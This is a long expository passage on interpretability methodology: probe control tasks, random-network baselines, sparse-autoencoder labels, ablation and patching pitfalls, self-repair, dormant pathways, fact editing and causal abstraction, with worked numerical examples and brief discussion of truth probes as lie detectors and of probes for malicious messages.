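A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that learns to match the activations for "walk" with the label "verb", regardless of the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels were random, they reasoned that only the probe itself could learn them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy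 on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. With invented figures, a probe that gets 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, whereas one that gets 96 and 70 has a selectivity of 26 and is the better instrument.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. They also found that probes on the second layer of ELMo, a language model, were about as accurate as probes on a baseline with random representations, but much more selective.

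Later work found problems with the control. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that the random task can be solved almost perfectly by a lookup table that gives each word the label it had in training and gives new words the most common label. If 5 per cent of the test words are new and the most common label is wrong for 80 per cent of those (invented figures again), the table is right 96 per cent of the time. Real parts of speech are harder, since a word like "walk" can be a verb or a noun. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Success on the control therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe. A layer that keeps words easy to tell apart makes random labels easier to learn, which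 lowers the selectivity even if the probe is the same.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A more direct control is to run the analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism being tested for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time picked out spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many spots and deliberately did not correct for the number of tests.

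The interpretability version uses BERT with random weights in place of the fish. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Without correction for multiple tests, some correlations were statistically significant, as about one in twenty would be by chance. A simple probe also did better than guessing.

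The standard correction disposes of those correlations. It doesn't dispose of everything, because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers. "Dreadful" and "wonderful" leave different traces in every layer, and with enough sentences a probe can learn which is which. The relevant comparison is therefore with what the same probe achieves on random networks, and the paper turns this into a test. One trains a probe on the real network and gets a score T, then gives the same architecture random weights B times and trains a probe on each copy. The p-value is

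p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If the real network were another random one, all B + 1 networks would be equally likely to rank first, so the real one would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. It is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper reports three trials of the test, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. Their lead over the random networks widened in the later layers, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from those networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In the third trial, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how a small language model, Pythia-160m, represented their names. The experimenters kept the model's learned input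 vectors for each word and randomised only the layers above. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly and ended clearly ahead.

What the test measures depends on which parts of the model are randomised. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the word vectors tests what the later layers add to them. Neither version tests whether the information is present, and the paper warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

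For the same reason, a model that uses a property can fail the test. Suppose such a model beats the random networks with probability 0.6, not 0.95, and a model that doesn't use the property still beats them with probability 0.3. A pass then raises the probability that a model uses the property from 50 to 67 per cent, and a failure lowers it only to 36 per cent. The sentiment result is a reason to distrust the earlier comparison with guessing, but weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

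Controls also have errors. Braun used probes to look for signs that a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe can separate two sets of questions merely because their text differs, so Braun estimated the size of that effect and subtracted it. One result looked significant at p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 when the calculation included the uncertainty in that estimate, and Braun reported no contamination.

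### A small part of a large layer

Random networks can also do well on probes because, if a layer computes enough random non-linear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how wide a network must be for this to happen. They took random points in a square, put the two coordinates of each point through a fixed scrambling function, and fed the result to small networks. A linear probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly from a network with random weights that was about 100 units wide. At that width, the probe's results no longer distinguished the random network from one trained to report the coordinates.

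They therefore also ran the prediction backwards, from the coordinates to the activations, to measure how much of the layer's variation is related to the property. In networks 1,024 units wide, the forward R² was close to 1 in every case. The backward R² was 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for networks trained without it, and about 0.2 for random networks.

The same test on DINOv3, a large vision model, gave a result in between. The images were simple drawn scenes with four people and two animals, and the probes had to recover the twelve numbers that set their positions. The forward R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for the same design with random weights. Part of that gap came from using a fixed penalty in the probe, since the random model reached 0.66 when Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the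 random model's probe as carefully as the trained model's. The backward R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. Twelve directions can hold only a limited share of a layer's variation, and in one of the two drawing styles the trained model reached 35 per cent of that limit and the random one 5 per cent.

Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. They conclude that training adds structure that a random network lacks, but that the positions are far from the main thing the layer varies with. Within the DINOv3 family, probes were more accurate on larger models, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of those models' variation.

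However, a network may well base its output on a property even if the corresponding direction accounts for only a hundredth of a layer's variation, because a later layer can amplify a faint signal. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their backward measure undercounts such signals. The measure is most useful as evidence against the stronger claim, common in talk of "world models", that the probed property is one of the main axes along which a network organises its inputs.

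### Probes on new kinds of data

Probes of language models show a drop much like the one between drawing styles. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to tell malicious messages from benign ones by the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. When they held out a random fifth of the messages for testing, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.998. When they instead held out one whole dataset at a time, the linear probe's average AUC fell to 0.814 on the seven datasets that contained both kinds of message, and the best of five types of probe reached 0.918.

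The probes failed completely on some datasets, which the averages don't show. One dataset consisted of 2,500 harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, and all five types of probe flagged at least 97 per cent of them as malicious. On a set of harmless Python exercises, the same probes made almost no mistakes. David and colleagues think this happens because the training data mix intent with other features of each dataset, such as format and subject, and the probes learn the mixture.

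The score of 0.998 was a sound estimate for new messages from the same 29 sources, with the same kind of guarantee that a behavioural test gives. It does not show that the layer separates malicious intent from everything else. The new datasets undercut that claim, even though every probe still did better than guessing.

### Information present and information used

A probe could pass all these tests and still detect information that doesn't affect the model's answers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data arranged so that a property such as verb tense could not help. Probes still recovered the property with accuracy well above chance. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, and training did not reward removing it.

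Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for use more directly with a method they called amnesic probing. One trains a linear probe, takes the direction w that it found, and removes that direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

After this step w·h′ is zero, so the old probe gives the same output for every input. A new probe may find another direction, so researchers remove that too and repeat the process until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then run the rest of the model on what is left. If its predictions get worse than they do when the same number of random directions are removed, the model was probably using the property. Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing the property worsened BERT's word predictions.

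Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing it, which they call steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for refusals. The experimenter averages a layer's activations over requests that a model refuses and subtracts the average over similar requests that it grants, which gives a direction r. For an activation h, the product r·h works much like a probe's score. Replacing h with h + αr, for some strength α, tests whether the direction affects what the model does. Earlier experiments found that such changes can strongly alter how often models refuse.

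A successful steering experiment shows that adding a vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour, not only that the two are correlated, but it doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour in the same way. Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may affect several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model wouldn't otherwise use. They also note that a direction found on one task or set of prompts may not work on another.

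### Can a probe find out what a model believes?

Some of the boldest claims for probes concern truth. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a language model's activations for true and false statements, and it could often distinguish the two. Another group showed how to find such a probe without labels, by searching for one that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. If these probes detect what a model takes to be true, comparing their output with what the model says could reveal when it is lying.

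The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann disputed this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They found that both kinds of probe failed to generalise in very basic ways. A probe trained on plain statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. A model that believes Paris is in France should also reject "Paris is not in France", so the probe was unlikely to be detecting what the model believed.

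They also had an objection that would apply even to more accurate probes. A probe could be detecting one of the many other properties that correlate with truth in the usual test statements, such as being widely believed or resembling sentences in an encyclopedia. Searching for opposite answers to a statement and its negation doesn't single out truth either, because whether most people would agree with a statement also tends to reverse when it is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann considered it an empirical question whether language models have beliefs, and thought these probes had not settled it. They rejected the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text.

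Others responded with better probes. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) reports directions that carried over from one set of simple statements to quite different ones. Altering activations along these directions could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. *Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation for why probes fail on negated statements. It describes two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose meaning reverses when the statement contains a "not". A probe trained only on statements without negation learns a blend of the two and makes errors on negated ones, while a probe trained on both kinds of statement can separate the two directions.

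This largely answers the objection about negation, and Marks and Tegmark's interventions are some evidence that models use what the probes find. The objection about rival properties is harder to answer. Truth and common opinion almost never differ on statements about which city is in which country, so a probe would be about as likely to succeed on them whether it tracked truth or what people generally say. Popular misconceptions would be a more informative test, because there the two differ. Even success on those would not fully justify calling what the probe finds a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for belief: the internal state should be accurate, it should be coherent across logically related statements, it should work in the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to do. A probe's score on held-out statements is evidence mainly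 about accuracy.

### Labels for features

With a probe, the researcher picks a property and looks for a direction that matches it. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the directions in the dictionary, usually called features, and c is a constant. The f's say how active each feature is on the text at hand, and nearly all of them are zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. (A second training run may also produce a rather different dictionary.)

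Dictionaries can have millions of entries, so researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. In a common procedure, which OpenAI researchers introduced for single neurons in 2023, one model is given passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label, such as "mentions of legal contracts". Another model then uses the label to predict how active the feature is on each word of some new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. In a version that needs less compute, the second model only sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't, and the score depends on how many it gets right.

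The score measures how well a description of the text predicts a number inside the network. Like a probe's accuracy, it is associational evidence, and it depends just as much on the choice of passages. If the inactive passages are about cooking and football, the description "legal contracts" will separate them perfectly from the active ones, even if the feature is active on all formal prose.

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and labelled the features with a standard automatic procedure. In many settings, the labels' scores were similar to those for trained transformers. The labels may have been correct. A random network gives the word "contract" its own pattern of activations, an autoencoder can pick that pattern out, and "the word contract" is then an accurate label for it. But the network has learned nothing about contracts, so a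 good score doesn't by itself show that a model learned a feature, let alone that it uses the feature in its computation. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting scores for random networks alongside those for trained ones, and measuring how abstract the features are, since one would expect to find features tied to a single word even without training.

Here too, steering gives a different kind of evidence. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues recount that when the researchers turned this feature up, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. A high label score alone would have given no reason to expect this drift.

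## What ablation and patching show about a component

Steering a model, as the Anthropic researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, shows what happens when someone adds to its activations. To find out what a component contributes in an ordinary run, researchers more often replace its activation and measure what changes. They call this ablation when the new value carries no information about the input, and patching when the value comes from a run on another input they chose. Both are interventions, so they can support the claim that a component matters to the answer.

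The experimenter needs a number by which to measure the answer. A language model gives every word a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For the Mary and John sentence, the usual measure is the margin m, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the odds between the two names. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an average margin of about 3.5 for GPT-2 small on such sentences, which means odds of 33 to 1. The effect of a component C is the average drop in the margin when the experimenter replaces C's activation with a new value c′:

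effect(C) = average over inputs x of [m(x) − m(x | do(C := c′))]

A component's average effect can be small even when its effects on individual sentences are large. A head that raises the margin by 2 on half the sentences and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of 0.

### What to put in a component's place

The size of an effect depends heavily on the new value. Take an invented neuron that adds its activation directly to the margin. Its activation is 5.2 when Mary is the first name in the sentence and 4.8 when she is the second, and the two kinds of sentence are equally common. For a sentence with Mary first, the four usual replacements give these effects:

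| Replacement | New value | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.2 |
| Average over inputs | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Value from a random other input | 5.2 or 4.8 | 0 or 0.4 |
| Value from a chosen input with Mary second | 4.8 | 0.4 |

Zero ablation tests whether the answer depends on the component's output, including any part that is the same for every input. It makes this neuron look very important, although nearly all of the 5.2 is a constant that carries no information about names. Inserting the average keeps that constant and tests whether the answer depends on how this input differs from a typical one. Inserting the value from a random other input tests much the same thing, but with a value the network actually produces on some text. Taking the value from a chosen input allows the most specific test. If the two sentences differ only in the order of the names, the effect must be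 due to that order, but if they also differ in length and subject, the test can't show which difference mattered.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small single-author preprint, describes a real case like the invented neuron. Yavuz gave a model with 0.6 billion weights ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked out 12 MLP neurons with large measured or estimated effects. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. But giving the 12 chosen neurons the values they take on other capital questions also changed almost nothing. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by about 0.12 from question to question.

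The group had passed the other common checks. It had much the same effect on rephrased questions, and zeroing it cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. A group of neurons that supplies a constant would pass these checks too, since the answer needs the constant whatever the question. Yavuz found no sign that the neurons carried anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. They might still distinguish questions about capitals from other questions, which a comparison using only questions about capitals can't detect.

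Some replacements also put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal operation. If a neuron's activation is always either +1 or −1, its average may be 0, a value it never takes. A value that does occur naturally can still be out of place, as when one head carries information from a text about cooking while all the others are processing Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that the activations after an ablation may form a combination that no input could produce. The network was not trained in such states, so its behaviour in them may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

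Ablation can understate a head's contribution because of a step that most researchers treat as a technicality. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its final list of numbers by a number roughly proportional to the list's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the model divides by less, which amplifies the other components' contributions. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if the smaller divisor increases everything by 2 per cent, the logit becomes 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. With an increase of 4 per cent, the logit would be 15.08, and removing a helpful head would appear to improve the model.

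Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of words where the head helped most. The divisor shrank in 91 per cent of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on random texts, in 99 per cent when they used its average output, and in every case when they used zero. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the right word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the divisor at its original value.

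### Necessary and sufficient components

Ablating components one at a time can mislead even when the replacement is a good one. Suppose two heads, A and B, together produce a margin of 4, and nothing else contributes to it. The effect of ablating them depends on how they combine:

| How the heads combine | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
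| Their contributions add up | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If either head suffices, an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the whole margin comes from them. If both are needed, each seems responsible for the whole margin, and their separate effects add up to 8, twice the actual margin. The separate effects correctly show each head's share of the margin only in the last case.

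Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, given that everything else runs as usual. To test whether it is sufficient, an experimenter can ablate both heads and then restore one. Restoring A brings back the full margin if either head is enough on its own, and none of it if both are needed. But A is sufficient only together with the layers that supply its input and the layers that use its output. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a similar point about ordinary causes. A short circuit that burns down a house isn't sufficient for the fire, which also needs something flammable nearby, and it isn't necessary either, since a dropped match could have started the fire instead. The short circuit is a necessary part of one set of conditions that are sufficient together.

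A complete answer would require ablating every combination of components. Twelve components have 4,096 combinations, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore usually choose a group by some other method and then test it.

Yavuz tested every combination within groups of 12 neurons, using riddles such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To solve it, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. The company Goodfire had reported that a larger model answered "Simba" when researchers removed 18 specific neurons, but still strongly favoured "Scar" when they removed 18 random ones. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a change takes, and studied different neurons in three smaller models. Yavuz patched in the values the neurons take when the model reads the first step of the riddle, "Who is the main character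 of The Lion King?", and checked whether the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

Patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 10 of 11 riddles for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped it. Fewer than 12 were often enough. The smallest groups that flipped the Lion King answer had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models, and some other riddles needed only one. In 3 of the 10 riddles that the full group flipped for Qwen, 7 of the 10 for Llama and 7 of the 8 for Gemma, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each flip the answer.

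Simple addition can produce these separate subsets, even without two mechanisms that are each sufficient. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group divides into three separate subsets that each do so. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven, and any two subsets of seven out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz's figures fit this explanation fairly well. The effects within a group were nearly additive, and separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 riddles with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so that comparison is only exploratory.

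Flipping an answer is also different from supplying the information behind the new one. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with their values from an unrelated riddle, the margin still fell by about 85 to 92 per cent (with wide uncertainty), compared with 150 to 190 per cent when the values came from the matching question. Part of the flip therefore came from disrupting "Scar", which values from almost any other prompt would do.

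### Networks that compensate

In the examples so far, B does the same thing whether or not A is there, but in real language models, later components often change what they do when an earlier one is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of each layer's importance in a model with seven billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is how much the answer's logit changes when one alters the layer's output and holds every other layer's output at its original value. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the outputs of later layers can change in response.

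For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because losing one layer should also damage the layers that rely on it. After McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, though they note that the replacement is only partial. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and lower it less once an attention layer that supported the answer is ablated. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

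These two reactions have different implications for what the ablated layer was doing. Suppose a layer has a direct effect of 1.0 on the answer's score, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.3. A later layer may have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the first layer's output, and stopped when that output was removed. In that case, 0.3 accurately measures the first layer's net contribution. Or a backup layer that normally does nothing may have added 0.7 after the ablation, in which case the ablated layer had contributed the full 1.0 in the ordinary run. The total effect is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the later layers before and after the ablation.

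Rushing and Nanda tested whether models compensate for losing a single head, using a million words and word fragments of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average but varied enormously from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The shrinking divisor alone made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They regard this figure as a rough indication because some of the ratios were so extreme that they had to cap them.

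Researchers first noticed such compensation in the Mary and John task. In GPT-2 small, three heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the remaining name into the answer, and when researchers ablate them, other heads, called backup heads, start to copy it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the repair to two heads that ordinarily suppress the copied name and do so less when there is less copying. The backup heads instead compensate by increasing the right name's logit.

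It is unclear why a network would compensate for damage that it never suffers in use. McGrath and colleagues found the effect even in a model trained without dropout, which had been suggested early on as the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Rushing and Nanda propose that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves a sign that the job is done. To test this, they gave GPT-2's backup heads the input that the main copying heads normally receive, and the backup heads began copying names. But heads that do very basic work, such as looking up the previous word, don't seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda also warn that some self-repair may be just a by-product of forcing the network into an unnatural state, as it is with the divisor.

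Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song after a while. Sudden silencing also upsets the circuits that receive signals from the region, so it made the region look more necessary than it was. Self-repair causes the opposite error by making a head look less necessary than it is. It also happens within a single run of the language model, without any change in its weights, whereas the birds needed time to recover.

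Self-repair weakens negative results more than positive ones. If ablating a head changes nothing, the head may be idle, or other components may have compensated for its loss. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how this affects finding circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out if compensation hid half their effect. They are more worried about heads of borderline importance and about narrow tasks on which compensation may be complete.

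### Pathways that are normally dormant

Patching doesn't have to replace a whole component. Researchers can also patch a single direction in activation space and leave everything at right angles to it alone. If h is a layer's activation on the original input, h′ its activation on the other input, and v a direction of length 1, then the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Makelov and colleagues used a tiny network to show how patching along a direction can mislead. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first activation doesn't affect the output, and the second would but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output. If we patch along the direction halfway between the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x′ = 5 into a run with x = 1, the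 hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced x with 5. The patch changed the output by using variation in the first activation, which has no influence, to make the second nonzero.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They searched the MLP neurons of layer 8 for the direction whose patching would best make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". Patching that direction cut the margin between the two names by 46.7 per cent on average, whereas patching the entire MLP layer, which includes that direction, raised it by 8 per cent. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed into a list of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no influence on anything later. After the researchers removed the part of their direction that has no influence, patching it cut the margin by only 13.5 per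 cent. They concluded that the original patch had created a route for the information that the model does not normally use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who belong to the group that developed the search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first argue that the test of removing the part without influence also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third activation carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part without influence, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction would count as an illusion under this test.

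That result depends on how one scales the remainder. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Both the genuine direction and the supposedly illusory one then pass the test, so it can't distinguish them in so small a network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden activations swaps the two directions. They don't think this applies to GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix different components.

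Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in GPT-2 reflects relevant structure, because patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, even though it cut the margin by 46.7 per cent. Cutting the margin by about half can be trivial when the margin is small, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the margins in GPT-2 are much larger. At the average of 3.5, a cut of 46.7 per cent reduces the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one direction in one layer, since several components normally contribute to the same signal.

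The more basic disagreement is about what a successful patch is evidence for. Wu and colleagues think a direction's ability to control the answer is a fact about the network worth knowing, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for it. That is reasonable if the claim is only that patching the direction can control the answer. If the claim is that the model uses this direction to keep track of the names when nobody interferes, the result for the whole layer strongly undercuts the patch as evidence. Makelov and colleagues consider the possibility that the layer does carry the information and a second direction in it cancels the effect. They find this implausible because they expect directions like the patched one in every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and an exact cancellation would have to occur in all of them.

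A patch that has a larger effect than patching the whole layer is a warning sign of a dormant pathway, but not proof of one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also shows this pattern. Patching that direction, which they found in the sum of all the layers' outputs after layer 8, cut the margin by 140.7 per cent, while patching the entire sum cut it by 123.6 per cent. A patch can also mislead when it is no bigger than natural variation. In the tiny network, the misleading patch changed the hidden activations by (2, 2, 0), which is half the length of the natural difference of (4, 0, 4).

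### Where a fact is stored and where one can change it

A second dispute is about how models recall facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. To find the components responsible, one can run a model on "The Colosseum is in" and patch in a component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component seems important for recalling where a landmark is. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of this method to locate facts in particular layers, then edited a fact by slightly changing the weights there. Their edit changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers, so that an input resembling b now produces the extra output a.

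If the edit works, it seems to confirm that the fact was stored in that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that many researchers have validated their findings this way, and calls the step reasonable but incomplete. A successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence of storage is stronger, that the edit has to be made there, or that editing elsewhere wouldn't work better. Makelov and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that such edits can succeed even in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored.

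A successful edit is therefore only weak evidence that a fact is stored where the edit was made, much as a high probe score is only weak evidence that a model uses a property. Even a very effective edit adds little evidence if editing other places works nearly as well. Meng and colleagues may still be right about where the facts are stored, and their patching results are separate evidence for that.

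Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation of why edits work in the wrong places. They show mathematically that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. The edited model would then produce "Rome" through that pathway, while whatever produces "Paris" stayed unchanged. They also cite evidence that edited models often don't change their answers to questions that obviously depend on the new fact. For example, a model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change its answer about which country the tower is in. Edits that reliably changed such related answers would be better evidence that the researchers had changed the stored fact itself.

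### From mattering to having a job

Even a well-chosen patch that activates no dormant pathways and triggers no compensation shows only that a component matters. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from the component's causal role, the operation it performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats a description of a component's function as a hypothesis that needs its own test.

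Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component supposedly performs and predicting from it where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head copies whichever name it attends to. Forcing it to attend to "John" should then raise the logit of "John", and the same should hold for "Alice" or a name that was rare in training. The logits of unrelated words should barely change. Ablating the head should make little difference in sentences that give it nothing to copy. If the head merely kept the model's activations in a workable range, as some heads do, there would be no particular reason to expect that forcing it to attend to another name would raise that name's logit, and ablating the head would disrupt the predictions for many words at once. Confirming the copying predictions would therefore favour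 copying over this alternative much more strongly than another demonstration that the head matters.

Makelov and colleagues ran a test of this sort in GPT-2 small. According to the proposed circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal that amounts to "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name", and the copying heads in later layers use it to decide where to attend. Without using the model's answers, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations after layer 8 would most shift the copying heads' attention from one name to the other. When they patched that direction from a sentence with the names in the other order, the margin fell by 111.5 per cent on average, and the model gave the wrong name 45.1 per cent of the time. If the copying heads did something else, there would be little reason to expect a direction calculated from their attention to reverse the answer.

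Evidence about a component's role can also show that a claim names too small a part of the network. Wu and colleagues looked for the signal about name order by patching each head in layer 8 separately, which almost never changed the answer. Heads 6 and 10 mattered most, but patching both together changed the answer less than 20 per cent of the time. A single head may still contribute to the signal, since patching it could shift the odds without changing the answer, but the claim that head 6 passes information about which name comes first to the later layers is too strong.

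A claim about a component's job also holds only over some range of inputs, and the sentences used in the experiments may be too narrow to reveal that range. Researchers who studied the Mary and John task called some heads "backup" heads because they seemed to copy names only after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda report that, on a wider range of text, the same heads sometimes copy names without any ablation.

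## How a complete mechanism is tested

Showing that a head copies names is far from enough to establish the algorithm claim about the Mary and John sentence, which also covers how the parts work together. A full mechanistic claim of this kind consists of an algorithm, the components that carry it out, and a mapping from each variable in the algorithm to the activations that hold its value. Without the mapping, "the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one" would only describe the model's behaviour.

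Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a criterion for whether a network really implements a proposed algorithm.

### Intervening and translating

Their criterion is causal abstraction. Let N be the network and A the algorithm. The mapping provides a translation τ, which turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a translation ω, which turns an intervention on activations into an intervention on those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that the mapping covers,

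τ(N(x | do(i))) = A(x | do(ω(i)))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same values as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example of a network and an algorithm that take true and false as inputs. The network's output counts as "true" if it is above 0, regardless of its exact value. On the input (false, true), the network outputs −1.2, so both it and the algorithm answer "false". Setting the algorithm's intermediate variable V₁ to true changes its answer to "true". Changing the matching activation in the network from −0.34 to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, so the network's answer also changes to "true".

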